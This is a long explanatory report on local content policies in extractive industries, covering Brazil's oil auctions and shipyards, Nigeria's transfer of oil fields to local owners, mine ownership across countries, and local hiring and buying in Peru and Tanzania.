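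The standard error of the R$17 billion estimate is larger than the estimate itself, so the data are compatible with no loss. The model also implies that entering a single deep-water auction cost a company R$24 billion, more than twice what the government collected in bonuses from all the deep-water blocks in the sample. Mittelstadt warns against reading this as a sum of money, because it also captures other reasons companies had for not entering. Since the entry cost does not depend on local content, removing the requirement raises deep-water participation in the model by only 2.8 per cent. The model therefore can't explain the fall in the number of bids that prompted the thesis.

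The extra cost of Brazilian inputs in deep water is better supported. Mittelstadt found it for every number of potential bidders he assumed, and the loss in bonuses was at least R$17 billion each time. His estimate of the companies' share of a deep-water field's value was also close to one from the Brazilian Petroleum Institute, an industry body. But he had to replace ANP's scoring formula with a simpler one, and he assumed that companies would keep their promises, although some may have expected to pay a fine or negotiate their way out. He found no cost difference onshore, but this may be due to the scoring rule. Most onshore bidders promised the maximum, so little can be inferred from their bids about what a higher promise would have cost them.

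### The shipyards and Sete Brasil

Platforms, drilling rigs and support ships are among an offshore oil company's largest purchases, so the promises brought a rush of orders to Brazilian shipyards. Demand grew after companies discovered huge deposits in the pre-salt, a layer of rock beneath thick salt far below the seabed. In 2014, about 20 floating production vessels, which process and store oil at sea, were under construction, and companies planned 48 more by 2025. That November, de Almeida and Martinez-Prieto thought Brazil could become one of the world's centres for the offshore industry.

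The most ambitious scheme was Sete Brasil, a company founded in 2010 to order 28 drilling rigs from Brazilian yards and rent them to Petrobras. Its shareholders included Petrobras, banks, and the pension funds of state companies' employees. Some of the yards did not yet exist. Sete Brasil depended on a single customer and on loans it had not yet secured, and it could survive only if the yards learned to build complex vessels on time.

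Oil prices fell sharply from the middle of 2014. In the same year a police investigation known as Lava Jato ("car wash") exposed a system in which construction groups bribed Petrobras managers and politicians in return for contracts. Several of these groups also owned shipyards. Sete Brasil's former operations director, previously a Petrobras manager, admitted taking bribes on the rig contracts. Petrobras cut its spending, lenders withdrew, and Sete Brasil sought court protection from its creditors in April 2016 without having received a finished rig.

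Direct employment in Brazilian shipbuilding has fallen from more than 80,000 in 2014 to fewer than 15,000, according to Datamar News' *Federal Government encourages shipbuilding in Brazil and aims to generate jobs*. The oil price explains part of this, since Norwegian suppliers also lost tens of thousands of jobs. But Norwegian firms had customers on several continents, while the Brazilian yards worked mainly for Petrobras and had not learned to compete for foreign orders before it stopped buying. The requirement probably made collusion easier by limiting the largest contracts to a small group of domestic firms, though it did not cause the bribery.

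Brazilian shipbuilding had already grown on state orders in the 1970s and then shrunk. In *Construção Naval* (2024), a chapter on the industry's prospects, Cembra hopes for a revival that "this time" has permanent and sustainable foundations.

### Fines, waivers and the 2017 cut

Fines for missing a target ranged from 60 to 100 per cent of the value of the missing local content, so a company that fell R$100 million short could owe R$60 million or more. When the shortfall was large, this was a much heavier penalty than Nigeria's, which is 5 per cent of a project's value. In July 2017, analysts at IHS Markit, a research firm that is now part of S&P Global, estimated that a pre-salt project using realistic amounts of Brazilian work would owe 1.8 billion dollars in fines under the existing contracts. Counting the fine as a cost would raise the project's break-even oil price by 14 per cent.

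A fine can change a company's behaviour only if there is a Brazilian supplier to buy from. Where the yards were full or behind schedule, the company paid the fine to the treasury and the suppliers gained nothing. The 2014 article proposed letting companies invest the money in Brazilian suppliers instead, and rewarding companies that exceeded their targets. The government later adopted a similar idea, described in T&B Petroleum's *Local Content*. Companies could earn credits, called Local Content Units, by helping suppliers expand, paying for innovation or exporting Brazilian equipment. The credits reduced their obligations under existing contracts.

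Companies could also apply for a waiver if they found no competitive Brazilian offer. The largest test was Libra, a giant pre-salt field whose owners asked to be excused from the requirement for their first production vessel. Sinaval, the shipbuilders' association, went to court to stop them. ANP had to decide whether a Brazilian yard could have done the job at a reasonable price. Norwegian officials made this kind of judgement before a contract was signed, and the percentage targets had been meant to avoid it. The authorities eased Libra's terms in August 2018.

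By then the government had cut the targets by about half for the 2017 auctions, to 18 per cent for deep-water exploration, 25 per cent for wells and production vessels, and 40 per cent for the systems that collect the oil and carry it away. Onshore projects had to reach 50 per cent. Local content no longer earned points, so companies had no reason to outbid one another on it. The government also lowered the fines to between 40 and 75 per cent of the shortfall and abolished waivers in new contracts.

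Existing contracts remained a problem because most of the oil that companies expected to produce in the 2020s came under them. ANP proposed letting holders of contracts signed since 2005 switch to the new targets. Letting winners lower their promises after an auction is unfair to rivals that lost because they had been realistic. The unfairness was limited because the proposal excluded the 2003 and 2004 contracts, which had the most extravagant promises, and ANP had capped promises in later rounds. The new policy went ahead, and Wood Mackenzie's *Brazil's new local content rules*, a consultancy's note for the industry, estimated that it would help to unlock 21 billion barrels of reserves.

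### Did the suppliers learn enough?

The loss to the treasury would be easier to justify if Brazilian suppliers had become better or cheaper. In *Local content requirements and their economic effect on shipbuilding*, a simulation for the OECD, Gourdon and Guilhoto (2019) found that abolishing or relaxing Brazil's requirement would bring large long-run gains to the Brazilian economy, after initial losses for the shipyards. Mittelstadt also found the requirement costly, but he estimated only the cost to the companies and the treasury. Gourdon and Guilhoto estimated the effect on the whole economy, using an input–output model that follows purchases between industries. When ships become cheaper, the industries that use them save money and can produce more.

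The model is static: it compares the economy before the change with the economy after everyone has adjusted. Hansen reports in *Theoretical new Jones Act Study generates very large impact numbers* (2019), a commentary from the Hawaii Shippers Council, that the two economists told him the results have "no time frame". They applied the same method to an American law that requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be built in the United States. In their simulation, dropping the building rule raised American output by $40 billion, although the commercial shipbuilding industry it protected produced less than $1 billion. Hansen found the numbers very large and traced part of them to river barges, which he thought foreign ships were unlikely to replace. The Brazilian results depend on a similar assumption about how strongly trade responds to a lower price. *Quantifying the Effects of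 Trade Liberalisation in Brazil* (2016), an earlier OECD simulation, also suggested that Brazil's trade policies, including local content rules, held back production and exports.

Research on suppliers has found more favourable results. A survey of 564 firms in the Brazilian oil and gas supply industry, combined with case studies, indicated that the requirements had strengthened links between oil companies, foreign equipment makers and Brazilian firms. Foreign makers of subsea equipment worked more closely with their local suppliers, and a group of small firms that had served the steel industry moved into shipbuilding. These firms improved their products, but the evidence that Brazilian-owned manufacturers had become better at innovating was much less clear.

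These findings can all be true. Mittelstadt measures what companies expected the rule to cost them and does not value what suppliers learned. The OECD simulation counts effects throughout the economy, but a static model cannot show suppliers' costs falling with practice, which is what the infant-industry argument predicts. The survey can detect learning but not what it cost, and it could not include firms that had left the industry. Without comparable firms outside the oil industry, it is also hard to tell whether suppliers improved because of the requirements or because Petrobras was spending so much.

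Katovich proposed a test that would address this by matching certified suppliers with similar firms that did not take part, then comparing the two groups' productivity, wages and exports from 2000 to 2019. The test would also show whether firms improved less in industries with few domestic competitors, as with generators. The government has had the data for this comparison for years. In slides published by Firjan (2026), the industry federation of Rio de Janeiro state, the federal audit court criticises the policy for checking percentages without measuring gains in productivity or innovation.

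### Raising the targets again

Brazil has moved back towards stricter rules and made more attempts to reward companies for exceeding them. In 2023 the National Energy Policy Council, which sets auction policy, changed the minimum percentages. By July 2026, contracts under the new rule carried R$1.9 billion in minimum investment, and the change could require up to R$228 million more in Brazilian purchases, according to *TCU contesta conteúdo local antes de leilão de petróleo* (Machado da Costa, 2026). The R$228 million is 12 per cent of the investment, which matches the 12 percentage points between the 2017 exploration target of 18 per cent and a target of 30 per cent.

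The federal audit court (TCU) objected that the council had not analyzed the decision's likely effects, which a 2019 law requires before a major regulatory change, as Jornal de Brasília's *TCU* (2026) reports. In May 2025 the court had already ordered its auditors to examine how local content rules affect competition in the auctions (TCU, 2025), the question Mittelstadt had tried to answer six years earlier. A 2024 law now requires the policy to take account of market conditions, rely on concrete industry data and weigh costs against benefits, according to *TCU* (2026).

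The 2024 law also gives companies a tax incentive to buy Brazilian. Owners of new oil tankers built in Brazil for coastal trade can qualify for accelerated depreciation, T&B Petroleum reports, which lets them deduct the cost from their taxable profits sooner. The treasury still pays for part of the premium, but this cost appears in its tax accounts, unlike the cost of a smaller signing bonus. Brazil's 2026 data centre law also ties conditions to tax relief. ANP (2026) has been working on rules for a contract clause that gives Brazilian suppliers an equal opportunity to bid and a right of preference, which resembles the Norwegian rule of 1972.

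Another provision of the 2024 law lets a company that exceeds its target under one contract use the surplus to cover a shortfall under another, provided at least one company is a partner in both. ANP hopes this will encourage companies to buy more in Brazil than they have to, and on 27 November 2026 it opened a consultation on how the rule should work for production platforms, according to Petronotícias' *ANP abre consulta pública sobre transferência de excedentes de conteúdo local*. Companies can also transfer surpluses from the oldest contracts, which have no minimum, so everything bought locally under them may count as surplus. If Petrobras spent R$300 million on Brazilian equipment for a field under one of these contracts, as it would have done anyway, it could cancel a R$300 million shortfall on a newer field without buying anything more in Brazil.

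## Nigeria: transferring oil fields to local owners

Nigeria, like Brazil, has rules on what oil companies buy, but it also moved many oil fields from foreign to Nigerian companies. Nigerian firms' share of the oil produced on land rose from 6 per cent in 2006 to 40 per cent in 2016. *Corruption as a Local Advantage* (Rexer, 2025) compares the same fields under foreign and local owners. Output rose after a transfer, apparently because the local owners' ties to the military brought them better protection from thieves, even though they ran the fields less well.

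### How Nigerian firms got the fields

In 2004 Shell, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Total and Eni produced 93.5 per cent of Nigeria's oil, according to *The local advantage* (Rexer, 2021), an early draft of the same research. They worked in partnership with the state oil company, NNPC.

Some Nigerian firms started with marginal fields, which are small discoveries that a foreign company has left undeveloped for more than ten years. The state can hand these to local operators. It awarded 30 after 2002, but only 11 appear as producing fields in Rexer's data. Brazil and Colombia later copied the idea, according to Mossman in the Nigerian newspaper Blueprint.

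Most of the growth came from larger fields that multinationals wanted to leave. Armed groups attacked oil installations in the Niger Delta from 2000 to 2009, when the government offered an amnesty to nearly 25,000 fighters. Stealing crude from pipelines then became a large business, and soldiers and police sold protection to the gangs. By 2016 thieves were taking 4.2 billion dollars' worth of oil a year, or 15 per cent of Nigeria's production. The multinationals sold fields on land and invested in fields at sea, which are hard for thieves to reach. Nigerian buyers borrowed from banks against future oil revenue. One of them, Aiteo, also bought the pipeline that carries its crude to port, the Mail & Guardian reports.

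The Nigerian Oil and Gas Industry Content Development Act of 2010 favoured Nigerian companies in the award of oil blocks. It also set minimum shares for local contracting and hiring, and took 1 per cent of the value of every contract in oil production to fund training and build up suppliers. A new regulator, the Nigerian Content Development and Monitoring Board, reviews companies' plans and checks whether the companies comply, according to Good Governance Africa, a think tank.

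The Act also changed who could buy a field. Rexer writes in *Dirty business*, a summary for a World Bank blog, that after 2010 officials were unlikely to approve a multinational's sale unless the buyer was Nigerian. Indonesia has forced foreign mining companies to sell shares, whereas Nigeria let foreign owners decide whether to sell but narrowed their choice of buyers. Shutting out foreign bidders probably lowered the price, in which case the sellers paid for part of the policy and the Nigerian buyers benefited. Companies that expect such a rule may also offer less for a licence, as bidders did in Brazil when they expected higher costs.

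### Comparing fields before and after a sale

Rexer assembled records on 314 oil fields and estimated the effects for 2006 to 2016. During that time, 56 fields passed from wholly foreign to at least partly Nigerian ownership. A firm counts as Nigerian if it is headquartered in Nigeria and no foreign company owns most of it. In 24 of the 56 fields, the Nigerian firm probably only bought a stake while a multinational kept running the field.

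A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the new owner with everything else that changed, such as the oil price. Rexer therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its basic form is

output = field's usual level + change common to all fields that year + *ψ* × local

where "local" is 0 before the transfer and 1 after it. Suppose a transferred field's output rises by 0.5 million barrels a year while output at comparable fields falls by 0.4 million. The estimated effect, *ψ*, is then 0.9 million.

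Nobody records theft directly, so Rexer counted oil spills. Thieves spill oil when they drill into pipelines. A government agency investigates the cause of each reported spill, and it attributed 68 per cent to sabotage. Companies have a motive to blame thieves, since they owe nearby communities no compensation for spills caused by sabotage, but Amnesty International checked 1,830 spills at Shell and Eni sites and found fewer than 5 per cent misclassified. Spills from other causes, mostly corrosion and broken equipment, show how well a firm maintains its field.

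| Outcome | Average change after transfer |
|---|---|
| Oil output | +33% |
| Theft incidents near the field | −45% |
| Spills from equipment failure and similar causes | +18% |
| Police and military action against oil theft | roughly doubled |

Multinationals chose which fields to sell, and they might have sold those whose prospects were already changing. Rexer tested for this with 36 fields whose sale stalled or collapsed, often because of litigation or the oil ministry's decisions. Nothing changed at these fields after the announcement, which suggests that the new owners caused the changes at the fields that were sold.

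The evidence that theft fell is stronger than the evidence that output rose. When Rexer allows for different year-to-year changes at each multinational, in the online appendix to *Corruption as a Local Advantage*, the estimated output gain drops from 0.96 million barrels a year to 0.43 million, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the fall in theft remains large. For onshore fields alone, the output gain persists, at 0.70 million barrels. The estimated gain more than doubles when Rexer counts as transfers only the fields that a Nigerian firm took over as operator, which helps to explain why the 2021 draft put the rise in output at nearly 60 per cent.

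### Why weaker operators produced more

Multinationals should have been able to buy protection, because theft costs an oil company far more than it earns a gang. Between 2012 and 2016, gangs sold stolen crude for about 12 dollars a barrel, nearly 85 per cent below the average world price. Tapping a pipeline cost them less than a dollar a barrel.

Suppose a gang wants to steal 100,000 barrels from a field and can sell them for 1.2 million dollars. It could pay the local military commander up to about 1.1 million to look away. The company would lose 8 million at a price of 80 dollars a barrel, so it could offer the commander 2 million to stop the theft. But the commander could take both bribes and let the theft go ahead. The company can't enforce a bribe in court, so it expects the commander to cheat and doesn't pay.

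If the commander owns 15 per cent of the field's oil income, the theft would cost the commander 1.2 million dollars. That is more than the gang can offer, so, ignoring the cost of sending soldiers, the commander gains by stopping the theft even without a bribe. Economists call the company's difficulty a commitment problem, and shares solve it because the owner automatically loses money when thieves strike. In Rexer's model, an ordinary bribe can also work if the company and the commander deal with each other year after year and both care enough about future payments.

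Records of company directors and shareholders fit this account. About 80 per cent of oil firms in Nigeria had some political connection, and local firms were no more likely to have one than multinationals. But roughly 30 per cent of the local firms had ties to military elites, while none of the multinationals did. Fields whose operator had an owner, director or manager from the military or police suffered about 43 per cent less theft than would otherwise be expected. Ties to regulators, cabinet members, elected politicians or traditional chiefs made no significant difference. Transfers were followed by raids on oil thieves but not by more policing of other crimes, so the area was not simply getting more police.

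Military ties were not randomly assigned to the companies in Rexer's study, so the link between those ties and theft is weaker evidence than the comparison of fields before and after a sale. Two other comparisons support the link. At sea, where there was almost no theft to prevent, local owners had no clear advantage in output and their fields had more equipment spills. The state oil company is also Nigerian, but its profits do not go to military officers who hold shares. The fields it ran showed no significant gain in output or fall in theft, and they had about four more equipment spills a year.

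Foreign bribery laws seem to have increased theft from the multinationals. After a company's home country passed such a law, as Britain did in 2010, its Nigerian fields had between 3.8 and 7.6 more theft incidents a year. Some multinationals had probably been paying bribes that gave them partial protection, since banning bribes would otherwise have had no effect on theft.

### What the gain was worth

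Some of the extra output was oil that thieves would previously have taken and that companies now recorded. Rexer divides the average gain of about 0.94 million barrels a year per field as follows.

| Source of the extra output | Million barrels a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil that gangs had been stealing | 0.23 | 25% |
| Oil that the firm would have produced later | 0.40 | 42% |
| Output that lower theft does not explain | 0.32 | 34% |

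These barrels differ in value to Nigeria. Stolen oil had already benefited someone in the country, though they received only a fraction of its world price. Postponed oil was still in the ground. Only the last row would represent oil that Nigeria might never have produced, and its margin of error includes zero.

Rexer puts the total gain to the economy at no more than 2.3 to 5.7 per cent of GDP, depending on how one treats these categories. The estimate includes effects on pollution and violent deaths, and it is a total for all 504 field-years of local ownership, not a yearly gain. The upper figure depends heavily on the unexplained output, which totals 160 million barrels. At 80 dollars a barrel, that is worth about 13 billion dollars, or about 3 per cent of one year's GDP, before Rexer deducts the cost of carbon emissions.

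Even the lower figure is an upper limit, because Rexer had no data on extra military and police spending to protect the fields, or on any difference in production costs between local firms and multinationals. Seplat, a Nigerian company, reported lower operating costs per barrel than Shell, but Shell's figure covered all its African business, and Seplat was probably better run than most local firms.

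The gain did not noticeably reach nearby villages. Rexer used a survey of 16,211 working-age Nigerians in 500 villages and found no change in employment or household spending near transferred fields, though more people worked for themselves. Deaths in violent conflict fell by about three a year around each field, but local owners burned off more gas, which harms children's health. The treasury should have gained something, since it can tax recorded output but not stolen oil, though Rexer did not measure tax payments.

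### Mines in other countries

The average mine produces less after a local takeover. *Comparative Local and Multinational Advantages in the Global Mining Industry* (Das, Katovich and Rexer, 2025) uses ownership records for 35,567 mines in 162 countries from 2000 to 2022, with output figures for 6,170 of them. It compares each mine with itself under different owners, controlling for yearly changes affecting its country or mineral. A change from entirely foreign to entirely local ownership cut output by 8.3 per cent. Some firms with a local headquarters have a foreign parent, and when the researchers traced ownership one level further up, the fall was 13.8 per cent.

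But where government worked about as badly as in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iraq or Myanmar, local owners produced 8 per cent more from the same mine. The gap widened with time. In badly governed countries, output twenty years after a transfer was 27 per cent higher than at comparable mines, while in well-governed countries it was 35 per cent lower.

A simple calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose a multinational could produce 100 tonnes from a mine and a local firm 92. In a country with honest police and officials neither loses anything, so local ownership costs 8 per cent of output. In a country with theft, extortion and arbitrary closures, suppose the multinational loses a quarter of its output and the local firm, which knows the right people, loses 12 per cent. The multinational is left with 75 tonnes and the local firm with 81, which is 8 per cent more. In general,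 the local firm produces more when

local capacity × (1 − local losses) > foreign capacity × (1 − foreign losses)

Local ownership can therefore raise output only where bad government causes large losses and the owners' connections reduce them. Nigeria's onshore fields met both conditions, but its offshore fields did not, because there was little theft for connections to prevent. Offshore work was also harder, so the equation gives a different answer there.

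Later work on the same mines supports this explanation. Das, Katovich and Rexer (2026) found in *The Local Advantage* that foreign owners lost their advantage in countries where governance got much worse between the 2000s and the 2010s, and local owners lost theirs where governance got much better. In badly governed countries, multinationals based in well-governed countries produced 12 per cent less than those based in badly governed ones. Experience of working in such places seems to matter as well as nationality.

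Communities near the mines benefited more than the Nigerian villages. After a local takeover, farm employment fell by 8.5 per cent and paid work outside farming rose by 5.4 per cent. Economic activity, estimated from night-time lights, rose by 1 per cent, and air pollution by 1.2 per cent. Das and colleagues think local firms find it harder to borrow and so use more workers and fewer machines. It is harder to replace machines with workers on an oil field, which may be why Rexer found no such change in Nigeria.

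Das and colleagues conclude that favouring local firms may be a reasonable second-best policy in badly governed countries but is likely to reduce efficiency in well-governed ones. In their 2025 version, they warn that such firms could entrench corruption and deter foreign investment. The figures also measure only output, so a government would need to know about costs and tax payments before it could say that a local owner was better for the public.

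### Owners on paper and owners in office

The buyers in Rexer's study ran oil fields or at least paid for a share of them, but ownership rules can also create partners who contribute nothing. *Local content policies and corruption in the oil and gas industry* (Martini, 2014), a review for the anti-corruption resource centre U4, describes how this happens. A foreign company needs a local partner, and officials with power over the contract tell it which one to choose. The company pays the partner an agreed fee and does the work itself. The fee works as a bribe that continues for the life of the contract and looks to an auditor like an ordinary business cost.

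Angola required foreign oil companies to work with local ones. An American company joined two Angolan firms in a consortium to explore for oil. Investigators later reported that the real owners of one of these firms included a minister of state and a former head of Sonangol, the state oil company responsible for the agreement. Martini also cites evidence that foreign companies in Angola paid illegal fees to front companies that could not do the work they had won.

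In Nigeria, shell companies won contracts to supply the oil industry, which raised costs and delayed projects. A licensing round appears to have benefited a senator who chaired the committee overseeing oil production. The 2010 Act also let the petroleum minister exempt companies from their local content obligations, and a minister could sell those exemptions.

Counts of local participation do not show any of this, since a front company raises them as much as a real one does. *Local Content Frameworks in the African Oil and Gas Sector* (Mushemeza and Okiira, 2016) scored seven African countries on how specific their rules were and on jobs, training and the participation of local firms. Angola and Nigeria, which had detailed rules, did better than Equatorial Guinea, Tanzania and Uganda. Chad had no specific law but did about as well as Angola and Nigeria. Mushemeza and Okiira credit this largely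 to its tax terms and to a centre that trained local companies and helped them deal with foreign ones.

In both Angola and Nigeria, powerful people received a share of oil income, but operators got different things in return. The hidden Angolan partners had influence over a permit, while the officers with shares in Nigerian fields could influence whether soldiers stopped thieves, and more oil reached the market as a result. But protecting pipelines was already the soldiers' job. In Rexer's model, if the state enforced the law without payment, the country would gain most by leaving each field to whichever company could run it most cheaply, probably a multinational.

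Martini's proposed safeguards include publishing contracts and reports on how companies carry them out, setting rules on conflicts of interest, and requiring officials to declare their assets. Several countries have promised to disclose beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. A minister would find it harder to sell waivers if the criteria for granting them were public.

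Disclosing the owners could have exposed the minister in the Angolan consortium. It would do less against a citizen who lets a foreign company use their name, because the register would correctly list that citizen as an owner. To detect this arrangement, a regulator has to check who does the work, who supplies the money and who can dismiss the managers. The same check would apply to a data centre with a local owner and a foreign operator.

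Rexer identified the officers with stakes in Nigerian oil largely from company filings, tracing some through holding companies, so making such records public would not by itself end their ownership. A rule barring officers and officials from holding shares would end it, but theft might then rise again at the local firms' fields unless the army and navy began to protect every company's pipelines equally.

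## Peru and Tanzania: local hiring and buying at mines

The sale of oil fields to Nigerian owners did not noticeably raise household spending in nearby villages. A mine can benefit its neighbours more directly by hiring them and buying from them. The best evidence that this raises incomes comes from Yanacocha, a large gold mine near the city of Cajamarca in northern Peru. Tanzania has tried to increase local hiring and buying by law. Its foreign-owned mines fill nearly all their posts with Tanzanians, as they did before most of the laws, but there is little sign that they buy more from Tanzanian producers.

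### Incomes around Yanacocha

Aragón and Rud (2013), in *Natural Resources and Local Communities*, studied the mine with annual household data from 1997 to 2006, a period in which it adopted a policy of buying more of its supplies locally. They compared households by their distance from Cajamarca, the city where the mine found its local suppliers. If incomes grew faster near the city than farther away when the mine spent more, they credited the difference to the mine's purchases. Rexer used the same method for Nigerian oil fields, except that an oil field changed hands once, whereas the mine's spending varied from year to year.

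Real incomes rose with the mine's local spending, but only in and around Cajamarca. The gains reached unskilled workers outside mining. When a local firm wins orders from a mine, it needs more drivers and cleaners. Other employers then have to pay more to keep theirs, and all these workers spend their wages in local shops.

Prices rose as well, for goods and services that people cannot easily bring in from elsewhere, such as housing. What matters to a household is roughly

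change in real income = change in money income − (share of budget spent on local goods × change in their price)

If a family spends 40 per cent of its budget on rent and other local goods, a 10 per cent rise in their price raises its cost of living by 4 per cent. A driver whose pay rises by 9 per cent is then about 5 per cent better off, while a pensioner on a fixed income is about 4 per cent worse off. Aragón and Rud found that real incomes rose on average, but some people may still have lost, most likely tenants whose earnings did not depend on local wages.

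The comparison cannot show whether Peru as a whole gained. If the mine moves a 10 million dollar contract from a Lima supplier to one in Cajamarca, incomes near the mine rise and the study records a benefit, although the country may be no richer. If the Cajamarca firm is also more expensive, the treasury loses some tax. Aragón and Rud also did not test a legal requirement. The mine chose its own suppliers, presumably starting with those that cost it least, and a quota could force it to use more expensive ones.

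### After the boom

The data stopped in 2006, while the mine was still a large buyer. *Fading local effects* (Orihuela and Gamarra-Echenique, 2019) studied Yanacocha as the gold ran out and found that the gains faded with production. It estimated how the mine's activity was related to the chance that a household within 100 kilometres was poor. The estimates were −0.146 for the boom and +0.149 for the bust, so the two nearly cancel. Self-reported illness followed the same pattern.

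Orihuela and Gamarra-Echenique also found that unskilled services had benefited, but manufacturing and skilled services had not. They conclude that the mine set off a consumption boom but did not build up local industry. People around Yanacocha earned more for a time, but the study offers little evidence of the learning that the infant-industry argument depends on.

Research on Peru as a whole is somewhat more favourable. *Poverty, Inequality, and the Local Natural Resource Curse* (2013) found that mining districts had higher household consumption, less poverty and higher literacy than otherwise similar districts, with smaller gains farther from the mine. These averages include all of a mine's effects, such as the tax money that Peru returns to producing areas, so they are weak evidence about the effect of purchasing alone. Arbizu, in a doctoral thesis at the University of East Anglia, found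 welfare gains that lasted up to five years after production began and reached neighbouring districts. Wages in mining districts rose and fell with the mining cycle between 2001 and 2019, much as they had around Yanacocha.

### Tanzania's laws

Tanzania has reversed its policy more than once. In 1992 the World Bank criticised rules that favoured local firms and workers, and advised African governments not to use mining to create jobs. Tanzania's next mining law followed that advice, and four large gold mines opened within four years.

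| Law | What it asked of mining companies |
|---|---|
| 1979 Mining Act | A plan for buying locally, at a time when there were almost no foreign mines |
| 1998 Mining Act | No local content; generous exemptions from value-added tax (VAT) |
| 2010 Mining Act | A plan for buying goods and services available in Tanzania, training for Tanzanians, and a plan for replacing foreign staff |
| 2017 amendments | Preference for Tanzanian goods and services, a purchasing plan covering at least five years, and annual reports |
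| 2018 regulations | Only Tanzanians in junior and mid-level posts; foreign suppliers must give a Tanzanian partner a share |

Disappointment over mining taxes drove Tanzania's later local content laws, which were partly an attempt to gain through jobs and contracts what the treasury had failed to collect. *Resource nationalism and local content in Tanzania* (Lange and Kinyondo, 2016) reports that the gold price rose from 271 to 973 dollars an ounce between 2001 and 2009, but royalties in 2008 were less than 30 million dollars. Of the five big mines that opened between 1999 and 2005, three first paid corporate tax after seven, nine and eleven years, and the other two had still paid none when Lange and Kinyondo wrote.

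### Hiring after 2010

Two studies of Tanzania's 2010 law seem to disagree about its effect on jobs. For *Optimal local content for extractive industries* (2018), Ellis and McMillan used a yearly survey of industrial firms from 2008 to 2012. The average number of Tanzanians employed at foreign-owned mines was stable before 2010 and then rose every year, while the number of foreigners hardly changed. These mines also spent more on training. Mines with Tanzanian or mixed ownership had no such steady trend, which Ellis and McMillan take as some evidence that the law mattered.

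Lange and Kinyondo looked instead at the foreign share of the workforce in official figures for the major mines. It stayed between 5 and 8 per cent from 2007 to 2015, starting at 6 and ending at 5, and they conclude that the law had no significant effect. Both findings can be true, because a mine that expands hires more Tanzanians even if the law has no effect on whom it hires, and gold mines had good reason to expand when the price was high. The survey also covered only 12 mining firms in 2008 and 18 in 2012, so one big new mine could move the average. The foreign share is the better test of a hiring rule.

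*Implementation of local content regulation* (Ramadhani and Maliti, 2023) follows one large, unnamed foreign-owned mine in Tanzania from 2018 to 2020. The Tanzanian share of its staff rose from 97 to 98 per cent, and the number of foreigners fell from 57 to 51. In 2020 foreigners made up about 2.5 per cent of the workforce but received 16 per cent of the wages. On average, each earned more than seven times as much as a Tanzanian employee. Replacing them with Tanzanians would therefore affect the wage bill more than the number of local jobs.

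The mine's plans for training Tanzanians to replace foreigners seem to have helped, since the Tanzanian share of wages rose from 80 to 84 per cent in two years. Tanzanians may have made less progress in senior jobs than it appears. Tanzanian engineers told Lange and Kinyondo that they met a glass ceiling and often worked under less qualified foreigners. At one company, only one of six senior managers was Tanzanian, and the press and some judges suggested that his or her post was ceremonial. Engineers also said that Tanzanians earned less than foreigners with similar qualifications, which led some of the best to leave for mines in West Africa, Congo and South Africa. Tanzania thus lost workers whose training it had partly paid for.

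### Why buying did not follow

There is less evidence on purchasing. The survey that Ellis and McMillan used has no purchasing figures for mines, so they could not compare purchases before and after the law. Official figures in Lange and Kinyondo show that local purchases fell relative to foreign ones in the first two years after the 2010 Act. In a 2013 industrial census, the average foreign-owned mine spent 1.38 million dollars on imported materials and 30,000 dollars on Tanzanian ones, so about 2 per cent of its spending on materials was local. It spent another 2.6 million dollars on services, some of which may also have come from abroad.

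By contrast, the mine that Ramadhani and Maliti studied reported that 85 per cent of its purchases went to local vendors in 2018 and 87 per cent in 2020. But three of its five largest local vendors were joint ventures with foreign companies, and the figures are based on who sold the goods, not where they were made. As in Zambia, a high local share can include a large amount of imported goods. Lange and Kinyondo note that mines could count fuel as entirely local if they bought it from a company registered in Tanzania. The percentage can also rise while local suppliers lose business. At the mine Ramadhani and Maliti studied, recorded purchases from local vendors fell from 380 million dollars in 2019 to 86 million in 2020. They do not explain the drop, and the 2020 figures may be incomplete.

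Tanzanian law gave two definitions of a local company. Under the 2017 amendments, a joint venture qualified if Tanzanians held half the shares. The 2018 regulations required a local company to have 51 per cent Tanzanian ownership and to limit its foreign staff.

Tanzanian suppliers had practical difficulties in selling to the mines. Companies near two of the largest mines complained that payment took between 45 days and two months. Suppose a trader buys goods for 90,000 dollars, sells them to a mine for 100,000 and borrows at 20 per cent a year. Two months of interest cost 3,000 dollars, nearly a third of the margin, and many small firms can't borrow at all. Tenders also required three years of audited accounts, which firms that had stayed outside the tax system did not have. Barrick, the Canadian company behind several of the mines, ran a programme to develop suppliers but gave it up after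 three years, partly because of the company's safety and technical standards and partly because of the difficult conditions for small businesses.

The tax system also discouraged local buying. The 1998 VAT exemptions still covered the established mines, so these mines could import without paying the tax. If they bought in Tanzania, they paid it and waited a long time for a refund. A purchasing officer told Lange and Kinyondo that importing therefore made more sense. The government had created part of the cost premium itself and could have removed that part by paying refunds faster.

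To bring in Tanzanian capital, the 2018 regulations required foreign suppliers to give a local partner at least 20 per cent of a joint venture. Ramadhani and Maliti point out that a foreign supplier investing 100 million dollars would need a partner able to raise 20 million, and that few Tanzanian firms have the collateral. If no such partner exists, the supplier may stay away or use a local firm as a partner in name only. Ramadhani and Maliti suggest letting several local firms share the stake or raising the money on the Dar es Salaam stock exchange.

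Tanzanian insurers also lacked capital. Their share of the mine's premiums fell from 25 per cent in 2018 to 18 per cent in 2020 because they could not cover such large risks. Tanzanian law firms, by contrast, received all of the mine's legal fees.

A Tanzanian company, AKO, won catering contracts at the large mines without a legal quota. Until 2007 these mines had bought all their catering from foreign firms. AKO offered good service at a much lower price, and by the time Lange and Kinyondo wrote, it was feeding workers at four of the mines and employed about 1,600 Tanzanians. Like the work that gained around Yanacocha, catering takes many unskilled workers and little capital. The gains were uneven, though. AKO's owner was a member of parliament from the ruling party, some of its staff earned less than the minimum wage, and a local cooperative complained that AKO imported much of its food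 from Kenya.

Results elsewhere in Africa are mixed. Ellis and McMillan cite a comparison of eight countries that found local content policies had done most for jobs and skills. Local purchasing rose in Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, but there was little evidence of a rise in Zambia, Namibia, Ethiopia or Burkina Faso. Hiring locally is probably easier than buying locally because it often saves the company money. A local driver needs no flight home or housing allowance, and the company can do the training itself. A local pump maker has to find capital and customers before it can match a foreign factory's price.

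### What a hiring quota can add

A quota changes who gets the jobs at a mine but not how many there are. Suppose a mine has 2,000 workers, of whom 92 per cent are citizens. Raising that share to 100 per cent creates 160 jobs for citizens. If new machines then replace a tenth of all workers, citizens are left with 1,800 jobs, 40 fewer than before the quota.

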